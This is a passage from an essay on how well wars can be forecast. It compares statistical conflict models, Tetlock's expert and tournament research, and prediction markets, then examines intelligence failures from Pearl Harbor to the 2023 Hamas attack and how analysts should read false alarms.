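PRIO's published list of the ten countries with the most expected deaths in 2026 also did not include Iran, where war broke out that year. The tenth country, Burkina Faso, had 1,200 expected deaths. Iran's absence is only weak evidence that the model failed, because a 5% chance of a war that kills 10,000 people amounts to 500 expected deaths. A model could have estimated a serious risk of war in Iran and still left it off the list. Lists of expected deaths communicate the risk of a new war poorly, which is one reason to publish whole probability distributions.

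*Catching the trigger including automated event data in interstate conflict prediction* found that machine-coded news events, the kind of data ICEWS used, did not help predict when conflicts between states begin or escalate, at least when used as monthly counts. The paper calls for better onset models and proposes a forecasting competition on interstate onsets, which neither VIEWS competition covered.

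### Is there a ceiling?

Two papers from 2017 examined how much these systems could improve. Lars-Erik Cederman and Nils Weidmann, writing in *Science*, thought people expected too much of them. Wars are rare, the data on them are poor, and the processes behind them are complicated and change over time, so they doubted that more computing power would make precise forecasts of major wars possible. They saw more promise in forecasts for limited areas and short periods. In *Conflict Forecasting and Its Limits*, Chadefaux asked whether the errors come from weak models and data, which researchers can improve, or from something inherently unpredictable in conflict.

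Outside observers have difficulty telling randomness from missing information. Mittermaier and colleagues point out that some apparent randomness may come from not knowing, for example, the main actors' motives. A coup can be hard to predict from data on rainfall and past deaths even though the officers planning it have known the date for weeks.

One indirect test of whether the older models were at fault is to see whether much more powerful methods produce large gains on the same data. von der Maase's HydraNet is a neural network that learns to continue a sequence of monthly maps of deaths. It uses only data on past violence, while VIEWS also had data on politics, geography and the economy. For state-based violence, HydraNet's average precision was 0.30, compared with 0.27 for the 2020 version of VIEWS. But its AUC was slightly lower (0.91 against 0.92), and its Brier score of 0.009 was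 worse than that of the no-change forecast. von der Maase describes the results as state of the art across all tasks, which is fair for average precision, the measure he optimised, but not for the others. HydraNet's average precision also fell from about 0.6 at the start of the three-year test to below 0.25 at the end.

ShapeFinder, the program described in Schincariol's *The geometry of conflict* (2026), is closer to an ordinary base rate. It takes the pattern of deaths in an area over the past year, searches history for the most similar patterns, and forecasts from what followed them. It measures similarity by how much work it would take to rearrange one pattern into the other, so it can match conflicts that spread at different speeds. In effect, it automates the choice of a reference class, and a user can look up the past cases behind each forecast. Schincariol reports that it was more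 accurate than the VIEWS ensemble. On the border between Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023, VIEWS forecast more than seven deaths in each of 19 cells and ShapeFinder in each of 8, while 7 cells actually had that many. However, this is an improvement in forecasting the extent of an existing conflict, and ShapeFinder has nothing to match in an area without recent deaths.

A few wars will dominate any test of these models. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025), which presents another deep-learning model and uses VIEWS as its benchmark, reports 57,166 conflict deaths in Ukraine between August 2024 and July 2025. The next highest total, for Israel and Palestine together, was 17,427. Scores that depend so heavily on one country could easily fail to reveal a better method.

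HydraNet's results suggest that the record of past deaths already contains most of what political and economic data can contribute, and that new ways of processing that record will improve forecasts modestly, mainly in places that are already violent. Forecasters with other kinds of information may be able to do better. If Gartzke is right that governments adjust to every visible sign of an opponent's resolve, the most valuable missing information about wars between states is what leaders are hiding, which public data on past violence can't supply.

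## Forecasting tournaments and the record of experts

A specialist on Russia or Korea has knowledge that a model like VIEWS lacks, such as information from personal contacts and a sense of how one government makes decisions. In the 1980s Philip Tetlock began testing whether such knowledge improves forecasts. He recruited about 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists whose work involved forecasting. His 2005 book on the study, *Expert Political Judgment*, is famous for comparing experts to dart-throwing chimpanzees, although its results were less damning than the comparison suggests.

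In Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner count about 28,000 predictions in total. A few were about war, such as whether fighting would break out on the Korean peninsula. The Scholar's Stage's *The Limits of Expertise* quotes another about whether the United States would go to war in the Persian Gulf. Many others were about leaders, policies and the economy.

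### Experts against simple rules

*Expert Political Judgment* describes the usual format of Tetlock's forecasting questions. Each question had three possible answers, typically that something would stay the same, increase or decrease, and the expert gave each one a probability on a scale from 0 to 10. Tetlock measured the experts' calibration and discrimination, then scored some mechanical rules on the same questions. One rule, the "chimpanzee", gave all three answers equal probability. Others used base rates or assumed that recent trends would continue.

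Overconfident experts can lose most of the benefit of knowing which outcome is likeliest. Suppose the status quo holds in 60% of similar cases and each of two kinds of change happens in 20%. If the Brier score adds up the squared errors for all three outcomes, so that lower is better, a forecaster who gives them equal probabilities averages 0.67 and one who states the base rates averages 0.56. An expert who gives the status quo 80% and each kind of change 10% averages 0.62. This expert always favours the likeliest outcome, but improves on equal probabilities by less than half as much as the base-rate forecaster does.

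Tetlock's average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than simple extrapolation rules. Experts also struggled to make better predictions in their own fields than specialists from other fields did. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that formal statistical models did much better than both the experts and the extrapolation rules. Those models estimate how a quantity depends on its own past values and those of other quantities, which suits inflation, published every month, much better than a war that has not happened yet.

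According to CXO Advisory, which summarises the book, forecasters overestimated the probability of change from the status quo and of rare events, and experts did so more than amateurs. People who know a dangerous region well may therefore predict too many wars there, possibly because they can imagine more ways for a crisis to escalate. Gardner and Tetlock mention that people often think a dam collapse that drowns many Californians is likelier than a mass drowning there from any cause, even though the second includes the first. A detailed story about how a border clash grows into an invasion could mislead a forecaster in the same way.

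The economist Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib (2007) that Tetlock's questions were too hard for experts and too easy for chimpanzees, the stand-in for random guessing. Tetlock deliberately left out questions with obvious answers, on which experts would have done well. The format also helps random guessing, because someone who knows the subject has already reduced the possible futures to three reasonable ones. Caplan's objection affects the comparison with random guessing, but not the finding that experts did worse than simple extrapolation on the same questions.

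### One big theory or many small ones

Tetlock found that the way experts reasoned predicted their accuracy, while their politics, qualifications and access to classified information did not. Using terms from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, he called experts who applied one big idea to everything "hedgehogs" and those who combined many ideas and sources "foxes". Hedgehogs called outcomes certain or impossible far more often than foxes did. As a group, hedgehogs were less accurate than random guessing, while foxes were more accurate than random guessing and sometimes narrowly beat the extrapolation rules.

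When events contradicted their forecasts, foxes also revised their estimates more than hedgehogs did. According to Collins, foxes made 59% of the change that Bayes' rule required, and hedgehogs made 19%. If the evidence should have lowered an estimate from 80% to 40%, a typical fox would have gone to about 56% and a typical hedgehog only to 72%.

Gardner and Tetlock concede, in Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011), that hedgehogs make a disproportionate share of the spectacular correct predictions. Hedgehogs also raise many false alarms, and whether the correct predictions justify them depends on how harmful it is to miss a war and how harmful it is to respond needlessly. Because of these false alarms, the person who predicted the last war may have a poor record overall. Television makes the problem worse. Tetlock explained to Knowledge at Wharton that an expert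 who wants attention should claim to know more than they do, and a producer can choose between a guest who confidently predicts a coup and one who expects the status quo to continue.

Bueno de Mesquita thought Tetlock should have compared methods rather than people. In *Judging Judgment* (2010), he argued that Tetlock chose his participants mainly for their knowledge of facts, and that few researchers who use explicit, testable theories had been able to compete. In *Fox-Hedging or Knowing* (Cato Unbound, 2011), he described his group-decision method as a mix of the fox and hedgehog styles, because he gathers facts from many experts, as a fox would, and then applies one theory to them, as a hedgehog would.

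Tetlock's own results give this objection some support. An extrapolation rule applies one idea to every question, more rigidly than any human hedgehog, yet it was more accurate than the average expert. Relying on one idea therefore can't fully explain the hedgehogs' poor forecasts. Their overconfidence and slow learning probably hurt their accuracy more.

Gardner and Tetlock replied that the hybrid approach might well work, but that a neutral referee should test it under scoring rules fixed in advance. They also wanted the model to beat the average forecast of the experts who supplied its facts, since such averages are often more accurate than 80% or more of the individual forecasters. In *Forecasting Tournaments Should Cast a Wider Net* (Cato Unbound, 2011), the economist Robin Hanson added that Bueno de Mesquita's earlier contests had probably compared hedgehogs with other hedgehogs.

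Bueno de Mesquita had already compared his newer model with a no-change rule. Using only data from 1980, the model predicted how democratic about 100 countries would be in each year up to 2008. In the 1980s its average error was 16% of the scale, twice the 8% for assuming no change. From 2001 to 2008 it was 19%, against 29% for no change. He concluded that the model had predicted change before it happened. But he built the model after the outcomes were known, and many countries became more democratic around the end of the Cold War, so a rule that every regime drifts towards democracy might also have beaten no change.

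Tetlock also doubted predictions that assume everyone is fully rational. He cited a contest in which the *Financial Times* asked readers to pick a number from 0 to 100, with a prize for the guess closest to two-thirds of the average. If people guess at random, the average is 50 and the best guess is 33. If everyone works that out, the best guess is 22, and if everyone keeps reasoning this way, it falls to zero. The winning number was about 18, so the average guess was about 27, and the typical reader had thought between one and two steps ahead. Bueno de Mesquita answered that a rational reader would avoid zero, because so many people would tie for the prize. He may be right about the readers' incentives, but a forecaster would still have needed to know how many steps ahead real people think. Someone predicting how two governments will respond to each other's threats has the same difficulty.

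### The IARPA tournament

In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence community, started a four-year forecasting tournament. Five university-based teams and a control group gave probabilities for 100 to 150 questions a year. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, whose thousands of volunteers made over a million forecasts on about 500 questions. Volunteers could change their forecasts daily, and their Brier score for each question was an average over all the days it was open.

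*Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014), written by the organisers, credits the win to training, teamwork, the selection of talented forecasters and better ways of combining forecasts. In *How much better can we get*, Tetlock gives rough figures for how much each improved accuracy: about 40% from finding the best forecasters, 10% from putting people in teams, 10% from training and 25% from the combining formula. Edge's *A Short Course in Superforecasting* says the project placed its top 2% of forecasters in elite teams and called them superforecasters.

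The combining formula made the crowd's average more extreme. If many people with different evidence each say 70%, their combined evidence probably justifies a higher forecast. A simple version of the formula squares the odds, which turns 70% into 84%. But it also turns a 5% risk of war into 0.3%, which could be a serious mistake. Suppose the base rate is 1% and two forecasters each move to 5% after finding independent evidence. Each piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio of about 5.2, so together they justify a forecast of about 22%. For rare events, a formula should therefore push the average away from the base rate rather than away from 50%. Tetlock and colleagues used a method based on this principle in a separate study of long-range forecasts. It did better than simple averaging over five and ten years, but slightly worse over 25.

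The project randomly assigned volunteers to either a training module that took less than an hour or no training. Trained forecasters had Brier scores 6% to 12% better in each of the four years. The lessons covered base rates, how far to update on new evidence, and common biases. From the third year, they also included advice to consider the key political players, norms and institutions.

In the fourth year, the project asked trained forecasters to mark which principles they had used in explaining each forecast. Using comparison classes (reference classes) was most clearly associated with accuracy, while political reasoning, including analysis of the key players, had no significant association with it. This is the closest the tournament came to directly comparing base rates with reasoning about what leaders want.

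That comparison is weaker evidence than the training experiment. Forecasters chose for themselves which principles to use, and the better forecasters may simply have preferred reference classes. In the first year, the project also tested a module that taught people to question assumptions and imagine best and worst cases. It improved scores by 11%, compared with 10% for the module on probability and base rates. So the experiment shows that a short course in careful reasoning helps, but not that base rates are the reason. This result fits the recommendation in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) that intelligence agencies add forecasting methods while keeping techniques such as scenario planning.

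### How much of this was about war?

The tournament can't have tested many outbreaks of war, because very few happened. At the historical rate of one new interstate war every two years, about two would begin worldwide over four years. Typical security questions were about smaller events, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile or whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person.

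IARPA also chose questions for which a reasonable forecast was between 10% and 90%, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. Few questions about the start of a war meet that standard until a crisis is well under way. The results are therefore better evidence of how well forecasters judge a known crisis than of how well they notice one early, and they are little evidence of whether anyone can distinguish a 1% risk from a 4% risk.

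Some forecasting skill probably carries over to predicting war. Tetlock's earlier study found that people who forecast well in their own field also did so outside it, and there is no obvious reason war would be an exception. But a 10% gain on questions about elections and missile tests does not imply a 10% gain on war, where base rates are much lower and governments have strong reasons to hide their plans.

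Even the best forecasters could predict only a limited time ahead. Tetlock told Edge (2015) that superforecasters predicted events 400 days ahead about as accurately as ordinary participants did 80 days ahead. He added that in earlier tournaments hardly anyone had beaten simple extrapolation when forecasting five years ahead.

### Forecasts over 25 years

The long-range study by Tetlock and colleagues tested forecasts of events that build up slowly, over longer periods than the tournaments covered. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked small groups of specialists and well-educated generalists how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about border changes through secession, force or negotiation. By 2022 he could score all the answers.

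| Topic | Share that changed over 25 years | Specialists' Brier score | Generalists' Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear proliferation | 12% | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Border change or secession | 23% | 0.097 | 0.092 |

The scores are averages over all three periods. Specialists on proliferation were clearly better than generalists, and their advantage did not come from predicting proliferation more often. When they put the chance of a new nuclear power above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists. Specialists on borders had no advantage. Both groups underestimated how many borders would change within five years, although forecasters generally tend to expect too much change.

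The border questions resemble war more closely, since the border changes included those between Russia and Georgia, Russia and Ukraine, and Ethiopia and Eritrea. It is unclear why knowledge helped with nuclear programmes but not with borders. Perhaps a nuclear programme leaves more evidence years in advance, such as reactors and enrichment plants, while a border can change because of one leader's decision. But both studies were small, with 13 forecasters in 1988, four of them specialists, and 34 in 1997, nine of them specialists on borders.

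Both groups beat the base rate on the border questions, even though Tetlock and colleagues calculated it from the actual outcomes, which no forecaster could have known in advance. However, that base rate gave every case on the list the same probability, so a forecaster could beat it by recognising that Armenia and Azerbaijan were a more dangerous pair than Japan and Russia. A narrower reference class, such as pairs that had fought recently, would have been harder to beat.

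The forecasters also had to answer in steps of 10% and were told to round anything below 5% to zero. As a result, 65% of their answers were zero. Tetlock's main study used the same scale, so it can't show how well experts judge risks of a few per cent, and most risks of war are that size.

### Prediction markets

A prediction market combines forecasts by letting people trade on them. A typical contract pays $1 if a war begins by a set date and nothing otherwise, so a price of 7 cents implies a chance of about 7%. Someone who thinks the real chance is 15% can expect to profit by buying, and enough buying raises the price. Markets give more weight to people who are willing to risk money on their opinions, and prices can change within minutes of news. Gardner and Tetlock considered markets one of the most promising methods, and the Good Judgment Project ran its own.

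Prediction markets are least reliable for small risks over long periods, because correcting an error pays so little. Suppose the true chance of a war within a year is 1%, but a contract that pays $1 if the war happens costs 3 cents. A trader who bets against the war pays 97 cents for an expected 99 cents, a return of about 2%. If safe bonds pay 4%, the trader does better with bonds, and the price stays at three times the true risk. Some platforms reduce this problem by paying interest on stakes. In a market with few traders, a modest purchase can also move the price a long way.

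A large crowd doesn't help if its members make the same mistake. If each forecaster's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average of n forecasts has an error variance of

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging even a million forecasts cannot reduce the variance of the error by more than half. Traders in prediction markets read the same news and often the same analysts. If most of them believe that an invasion would be too costly to be rational, as many analysts believed about Russia in early 2022, the market price will reflect that belief no matter how many people trade.

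Insider trading could make prices more accurate, because insiders know what governments are hiding, but events in 2026 suggest that this doesn't always help the public. Shortly before American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, someone using an anonymous Polymarket account bet roughly $30,000 that he would lose power and made more than $400,000. Those figures imply an average price of about 7 or 8 cents, so the public still saw a low probability while this trader was buying. In February, Israeli prosecutors charged a military reservist and a civilian with using classified information to bet on military operations. The risk of trading against insiders also gives other people a reason to stay out, which makes the market thinner.

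Traders also have to predict how the platform will settle the contract. After the raid on Venezuela, Polymarket decided that it did not count as an invasion, and people who had bet on an invasion protested. In March 2025 a contract on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States settled as "yes", but the two governments did not sign a deal until 30 April. Suppose the chance of a full invasion is 3%, the chance of a limited raid is 20%, and traders see a 30% chance that the platform would count a raid as an invasion. The fair price is 3 + 0.3 × 20 = 9 cents, which is three times the chance of an invasion.

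### Judging a forecaster by one war

Tournaments measure calibration well when events are common, because each forecaster answers enough questions for a pattern to show. For rare events, the same check needs far more cases than any tournament has supplied. Suppose the true risk in a set of crises is 5%, and one forecaster always says 5% while another always says 2%. The first forecaster's expected lead in Brier score would reach twice its standard error only after about 850 independent crises. AI systems that enter forecasting contests would need just as many cases, though they can answer many more questions than a person can.

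A single war can reverse the ranking of two groups of forecasters. In 1997 Tetlock also asked his forecasters about nuclear war, and the proliferation specialists gave it a 5% chance within ten years, compared with 13% from the others. No nuclear war happened, so the specialists have the better score. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if one had broken out before 2007, the specialists would have had the worse score, 0.85 compared with 0.73. They recommend logarithmic scoring for such events because it penalizes a forecaster much more heavily for giving a tiny probability to something that happens.

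A single outcome provides some evidence about which forecaster is better. If one forecaster gave war a 20% chance and another gave it 5%, war favours the first by 4 to 1, while peace favours the second by only about 1.2 to 1. This comparison is fair if someone chose the two forecasters beforehand. But after a war, journalists tend to look for whoever gave the highest probability, and among thousands of forecasters, someone will nearly always have given a high one.

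## Surprise attacks and false alarms: the case studies

After a surprise attack, investigators can often read what the forecasters saw, what they concluded and why, in far more detail than forecasting tournaments record. Five cases are especially well documented: Pearl Harbor in 1941, the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, the Arab attack on Israel in 1973, Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 and the Hamas attack of October 2023. The Cuban case was a secret deployment, not a war. In these cases, forecasters reasoned badly about what a rational enemy would do, and equally badly from what had happened before. But all five ended in a surprise, so they cannot show how often either kind of reasoning fails.

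### Pearl Harbor and Cuba

American officials correctly expected Japan to start a war in December 1941, but they were wrong about where. They had broken Japan's diplomatic code, and on 27 November the US Navy sent its Pacific commanders a "war warning" telling them to expect an attack within days. The message listed the Philippines, Thailand and Borneo as possible targets, but not Hawaii. Other evidence pointed to Hawaii. In September Tokyo had asked its consulate in Honolulu to report which ships lay in which part of Pearl Harbor, and by early December the navy had lost track of Japan's main aircraft carriers. On the morning of the attack an army radar station detected the approaching planes, but the officer on duty took them for American bombers due from California.

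In March 1941 two American commanders in Hawaii warned that the most likely and dangerous form of attack there was an air attack, probably from carriers. Japan had also opened its war with Russia in 1904 with a surprise attack on a fleet in harbour. But before the attack on Pearl Harbor, many American officials assumed that Japan would take the oil of Southeast Asia and avoid directly attacking a much stronger country. They did not take into account how much waiting would hurt Japan. Japanese leaders knew they would probably lose a long war, but they expected their position to get worse every month under the American oil embargo, and they hoped that a heavy first blow would lead to a negotiated peace.

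In an estimate dated 19 September 1962, American intelligence agencies concluded that the Soviet Union, which was already delivering large quantities of weapons to Cuba, would probably not put nuclear missiles there. They reasoned that a missile base would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date" and that Moscow must know it might provoke an American attack. The first reason relies on a base rate and the second on a rational actor model. On 14 October an American spy plane photographed missile sites in Cuba.

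Sherman Kent, who chaired the board responsible for the estimate, defended most of its reasoning. He explained in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964) that the agencies had almost no direct evidence. The CIA's inspector general later found eight suggestive reports among more than a thousand. Kent thought two or three of them should have made analysts stop and think, but none had arrived by 19 September. Aerial photographs had also repeatedly disproved reports from observers on the ground.

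Kent wrote that his analysts had missed the deployment "because we could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake". They had correctly judged how the Americans would react, while Khrushchev had misjudged it. Kent saw this as a partial vindication, but the agencies were supposed to predict what Khrushchev would do, including his mistakes. Kent's stronger argument is that no method can tell when a leader is about to make a dramatic mistake. A forecaster can still allow for how often leaders make them. States that started wars after 1945 failed to win about two-thirds of them, so a government's apparent interest in avoiding a disaster is weak evidence that it will avoid one.

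The precedent was also less reliable than it looked, because the reference class omitted the most important case. Historians later learned that the Soviet Union had briefly stationed nuclear missiles in East Germany in 1959.

### Israel in 1973

Israeli military intelligence had a theory of Egyptian behaviour that became known as "the conception". The Agranat Commission (1974), Israel's official inquiry into the 1973 war, described its two parts: Egypt would not attack until its air force could strike deep inside Israel and paralyse the main airfields, and Syria would not launch an all-out attack without Egypt. On this theory, Israel was safe from both countries as long as Egypt lacked the aircraft.

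This theory assumed that Egypt would fight only to win, but President Anwar Sadat had a more limited military aim. An intelligence message in the Israel State Archives predicted that Egyptian troops would cross the Suez Canal and try to take a strip about 10 km deep. Anti-aircraft missiles on Egypt's side of the canal could protect troops that close, so Egypt did not have to destroy Israel's airfields first. Sadat mainly wanted to break a diplomatic deadlock and recover the Sinai Peninsula, which Israel had captured in 1967.

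There were many warnings. According to Brookings, King Hussein of Jordan flew secretly to Israel on 25 September and told the prime minister that Syrian forces were in position to attack. Four days later the CIA circulated a report on a Syrian plan to seize the Golan Heights. It named three infantry divisions that had completed their deployment and said that brigade commanders were already briefing their battalions. Keinon reports in *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning* that the Israeli army reprimanded an intelligence officer for predicting a Syrian attack.

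On 5 October 1973 Israeli military intelligence still put the probability of war at "low" and even "lower than low". Its director changed his mind early the next morning and at about 4:30 told the army to expect war at 18:00, but it began at about 14:00. He had earlier assured the army that he could always give enough warning to call up the reserves, and the army had based its defence plans on that assurance. The Agranat Commission found no grounds for the assurance.

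American analysts made much the same mistake. On the day of the attack, a CIA bulletin called a military adventure by Syria's president "suicidal", as Penney (2012) recounts in *Intelligence and the 1973 Arab-Israeli War*. Analysts doubted that Arab leaders would start a war they expected to lose, and Penney, a CIA historian, calls this "rational actor" fallacy one cause of the failure. He points out that the war could still be rational as a way to restore Arab prestige or make other countries press for a settlement.

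The rational actor model that failed in Israel produced one correct American forecast when analysts assumed that political goal instead. On 31 May, Roger Merrick and his colleagues in the State Department's intelligence bureau gave a "better than even bet" that war would come by autumn. According to the National Security Archive (2013), which published the memo, they reasoned that Sadat had tried diplomacy and got nowhere, that his army was ready, and that a war might force the great powers to intervene.

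But knowing Egypt's goal was not enough to predict the war. In a CIA estimate of 17 May, which Penney also quotes, analysts wrote that Egypt, if it attacked, would expect no military gain and would accept military losses. Five months later, in October, the agency still thought war unlikely.

A base rate helped to persuade them. Sadat had called 1971 the year of decision, and it had passed without a war. Egypt had also held large exercises year after year. In the CIA's *Post-Mortem on Middle East War* (1973), a collection of internal memos, an officer wrote that analysts had seen the Egyptian activity of late September as "essentially carbon copies" of earlier exercises. He added that the investigators had to find out how this build-up differed and why analysts had discounted the differences.

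Some differences from earlier exercises were visible at the time. According to Tablet, the president's daily brief of 5 October described the Egyptian exercises as larger and more realistic than previous ones, but not as preparations for an attack. The Agranat Commission called the size of the forces along both fronts unprecedented. Suppose that one build-up in twenty is cover for a real attack, and that a build-up of record size is eight times as likely when an attack is coming as when it is not. A record build-up would then raise the probability of war from 5% to about 30%. These figures are invented to show how a forecaster can combine the record of past exercises with new evidence.

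Egypt made that harder by hiding the plan from most of its own officers. The Jerusalem Post's *Over 93% of Egyptian officers did not know about Yom Kippur War* cites testimony to the Agranat Commission that at least 93% of Egypt's officers were unaware of the attack two days beforehand. Almost any officer a spy questioned would have sincerely said that the preparations were an exercise.

### Kuwait in 1990

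On 17 July 1990 Saddam Hussein accused Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates of robbing Iraq by pumping too much oil, and threatened "effective action". By 25 July, according to Al-Monitor (2015), Iraq had mobilised more than 100,000 troops. Analysts broadly agreed about what they could see, but disagreed about whether Saddam meant to invade or only to frighten Kuwait into paying.

In a daily brief of 25 July (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1990), American intelligence analysts correctly judged that the force on the border would be able to carry out whatever Saddam decided. But they guessed wrong about Iraq's intentions, expecting any first move to be "a limited operation" to increase the pressure.

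Charles Allen, the US national intelligence officer for warning, was more alarmed. According to *The Generals' War*, a 1995 book by Michael Gordon and Bernard Trainor, he warned on the same day that the chance of some kind of military operation was above 60%. Allen told Dennis Mitzel, an air force officer, in an interview that the force was much larger than Iraq needed to seize Kuwait's share of the Rumaila oil field, which straddles the border. Mitzel (1997), in *When Will We Listen?*, reports that Allen relied mainly on images of the troops rather than Saddam's speeches.

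Allen's argument can be expressed as a likelihood ratio. A large force is consistent with either a bluff or an attack, but a force well beyond what a bluff or a small land grab requires costs more and gains the government little unless it plans something bigger. If the base rate of war after a build-up between rivals is 20%, as in the earlier invented example, a forecast of 60% implies that a force of this size is six times as likely when war follows as when it doesn't.

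His superiors trusted the Arab leaders who knew Saddam personally. As late as 31 July, King Hussein and Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, assured Washington that Saddam was blustering. Israel's foreign intelligence service thought his threats to Israel were meant to deter an Israeli attack. There was also good reason to expect a deal. The Gulf states had agreed to cut oil production and raise the price by two dollars a barrel, so Saddam's threats appeared to be working.

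Both methods supported the prediction of no invasion. Mitzel quotes James Baker, then the secretary of state, who wrote that "no realistic calculation of his interests" could have foreseen a full invasion. Arab governments, and many Western analysts who listened to them, also believed that one Arab state would not invade another. They should have doubted this, because in 1961 Britain had thought an Iraqi attack on Kuwait so likely that it sent troops there.

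Baker's calculation assumed that Saddam saw his situation roughly as Washington did. *The Origins of the Iraqi Invasion of Kuwait Reconsidered* (2023) describes a leader who expected about five years of unchallenged American power and feared how the United States and Israel would use it. He also seems to have doubted that the United States would fight for Kuwait. Someone with both beliefs could think waiting was dangerous and attacking fairly safe.

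Mitzel goes too far, however, when he argues that Saddam's speeches alone made the invasion nearly certain by 17 July. He found threats in speeches that came before an invasion, but to judge how well threats predict invasions, he would also need to count the threats that no invasion followed. His own paper includes a possible example. In April 1990 Saddam said that fire would "eat up half of Israel" if it attacked Iraq, but he invaded Kuwait that summer.

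In any case, intelligence agencies told the US administration on 27 and 28 July that Iraq might invade, and Iraq switched on its air defence radars on the 29th, according to a chronology from the US Department of Defense (1996). Iraq invaded on 2 August.

### The Hamas attack of 2023

On 7 October 2023 Hamas-led militants from Gaza killed nearly 1,200 people in Israel and took 251 hostages. The year before, Israeli intelligence had obtained Hamas's plan for such an attack, which it called "Jericho Wall". JNS reports that military intelligence dismissed the plan as unrealistic.

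*Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) lists many later warnings. Border observers, most of them young women, repeatedly reported what looked like rehearsals. A security review in late September found that six Hamas battalions were drilling every week, but an intelligence officer played this down, reasoning that calm brought Gaza economic benefits. When a sergeant in military intelligence wrote that Hamas had practised the plan and knew how to carry it out, a senior officer answered, "It sounds imaginary to me."

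The Israeli military's inquiry into the October 7 attack blamed a false belief about what Hamas wanted. NPR's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025) quotes its finding that officers had wrongly assumed Hamas was "neither interested nor preparing for a large-scale war". They thought it preferred to govern Gaza, a belief Hamas deliberately encouraged. According to the inquiry, as quoted by The Media Line, officials also hoped better living conditions would reduce Hamas's motivation to fight. World Israel News says the inquiry also faulted the assumption that Hamas was a "rational organization" deterred by earlier wars. But an organisation can rationally plan a large attack if it values armed struggle more than wages and investment.

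Past experience made the same error more likely. Hanauer and Connell find that intelligence officers prepared for the methods Hamas had already used, mainly rockets and smaller raids. Hamas had never launched an invasion on this scale. According to DW, Hamas had considered carrying out its plan during the 11-day war of May 2021, when Israeli intelligence did not know the plan existed. After that war, Israeli officers concluded that they had deterred Hamas.

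### Sorting the errors

In four of the five cases, analysts combined a rational actor argument with an argument from past behaviour.

| Case | What a rational enemy would supposedly do | What past behaviour supposedly showed |
|---|---|---|
| Pearl Harbor, 1941 | Avoid a direct attack on a much stronger country | Little role |
| Cuba, 1962 | Avoid provoking an American attack | The Soviet Union did not put such missiles abroad |
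| Israel, 1973 | Avoid a war it could not win | Build-ups turned out to be exercises |
| Kuwait, 1990 | Use its army to extract money | Arab states did not invade one another |
| Gaza, 2023 | Protect its rule and economic gains | Hamas used rockets and smaller raids |

The two arguments were less independent than they looked. If a government stays at peace because it would lose too much by attacking, its peaceful record and its apparent interests reflect the same fact. An analyst who treats them as separate evidence counts that fact twice. Both arguments also fail if the government's goals change or waiting becomes more harmful to it.

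Analysts' most important errors in 1973 and 2023 were about the attacker's goals, because they put too much weight on military victory or economic gain. In Cuba and Kuwait, where the attacker apparently misjudged how the United States would respond, it mattered more that analysts were wrong about its beliefs. A forecaster can guard against mistaking the goal by asking what else the attack might achieve, as Merrick did. Judging another leader's beliefs requires finding out what that leader has been told, and by whom. Kent suspected that Khrushchev trusted stolen secrets more than his ambassador's reports.

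The same correct fact can support opposite forecasts. The CIA memos of October 1973 mention that Egypt and Syria had earlier been on better terms with Moscow. Analysts may have seen this decline in relations as a reason for Arab leaders not to attack, while the leaders may have seen it as a reason to attack before their armies got weaker.

Deception makes base rates especially misleading, because an attacker can create the cases they are calculated from. Each harmless exercise near a border lowers the observed rate at which exercises turn into attacks. Egypt's deception worked partly because so many of its earlier exercises had been harmless. Deception does not explain every failure to predict an attack, though. Britain's ambassador to Saudi Arabia credited Iraq with an elaborate deception in 1990, but Mitzel thinks Iraq's opponents mostly deceived themselves.

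### Alarms without a war

Historians study these cases because an attack came, which makes the analysts look worse than they may have been. Imagine an intelligence office that gives each of 100 crises a 10% chance of war and is perfectly calibrated, so ten wars break out. After each war, an inquiry finds that the office called war unlikely and overlooked several warnings. Nobody investigates the other 90 crises, many of which probably had similar warnings. The political scientist Robert Jervis criticised official inquiries for looking at failures without comparing them with cases that analysts got right.

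In 2017 North Korea tested long-range missiles and its most powerful nuclear bomb, and President Trump threatened it with "fire and fury". In October the former CIA director John Brennan put the chance of a military conflict at one in four or one in five. In December Senator Lindsey Graham gave a 30% chance that Trump would attack, rising to 70% if North Korea tested another bomb. Diplomacy began early in 2018 instead. About 17% of international crises since 1945 have become full-scale wars, so these forecasts were not absurd, but nobody can tell from the peaceful outcome whether the true risk was 25% or 2%.

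In the spring of 2021, Russia moved roughly 100,000 troops towards Ukraine and into Crimea, and the American command in Europe raised its alert level. On 22 April the Russian defence minister announced that the exercise was over and ordered the troops back to their bases, although much of their equipment stayed. The build-up looked like a bluff, so it gave people a reason to expect another bluff before Russia invaded in 2022.

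Iraq threatened Kuwait again in October 1994. *Iraq Sends Troops to Kuwait Border; U.S. Issues Threat* (Los Angeles Times, 1994) reported that officials admitted they did not know whether Saddam was planning to invade or trying to get the United Nations to lift sanctions. The United States sent forces and Iraq withdrew. The threat may have been a false alarm, or the American response may have prevented a war. The same is true of Britain's deployment in 1961. Mitzel treats the British warning as correct because Iraq did not invade after the troops arrived, but Iraq also would not have invaded if it had been bluffing.

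People who live through such alarms start to discount them, and up to a point they are right to. Suppose an analyst starts with no idea how often a certain government's build-ups lead to war and considers every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. Under Bayes' rule, after n build-ups without a war, the chance that the next one leads to war is

1 / (n + 2).

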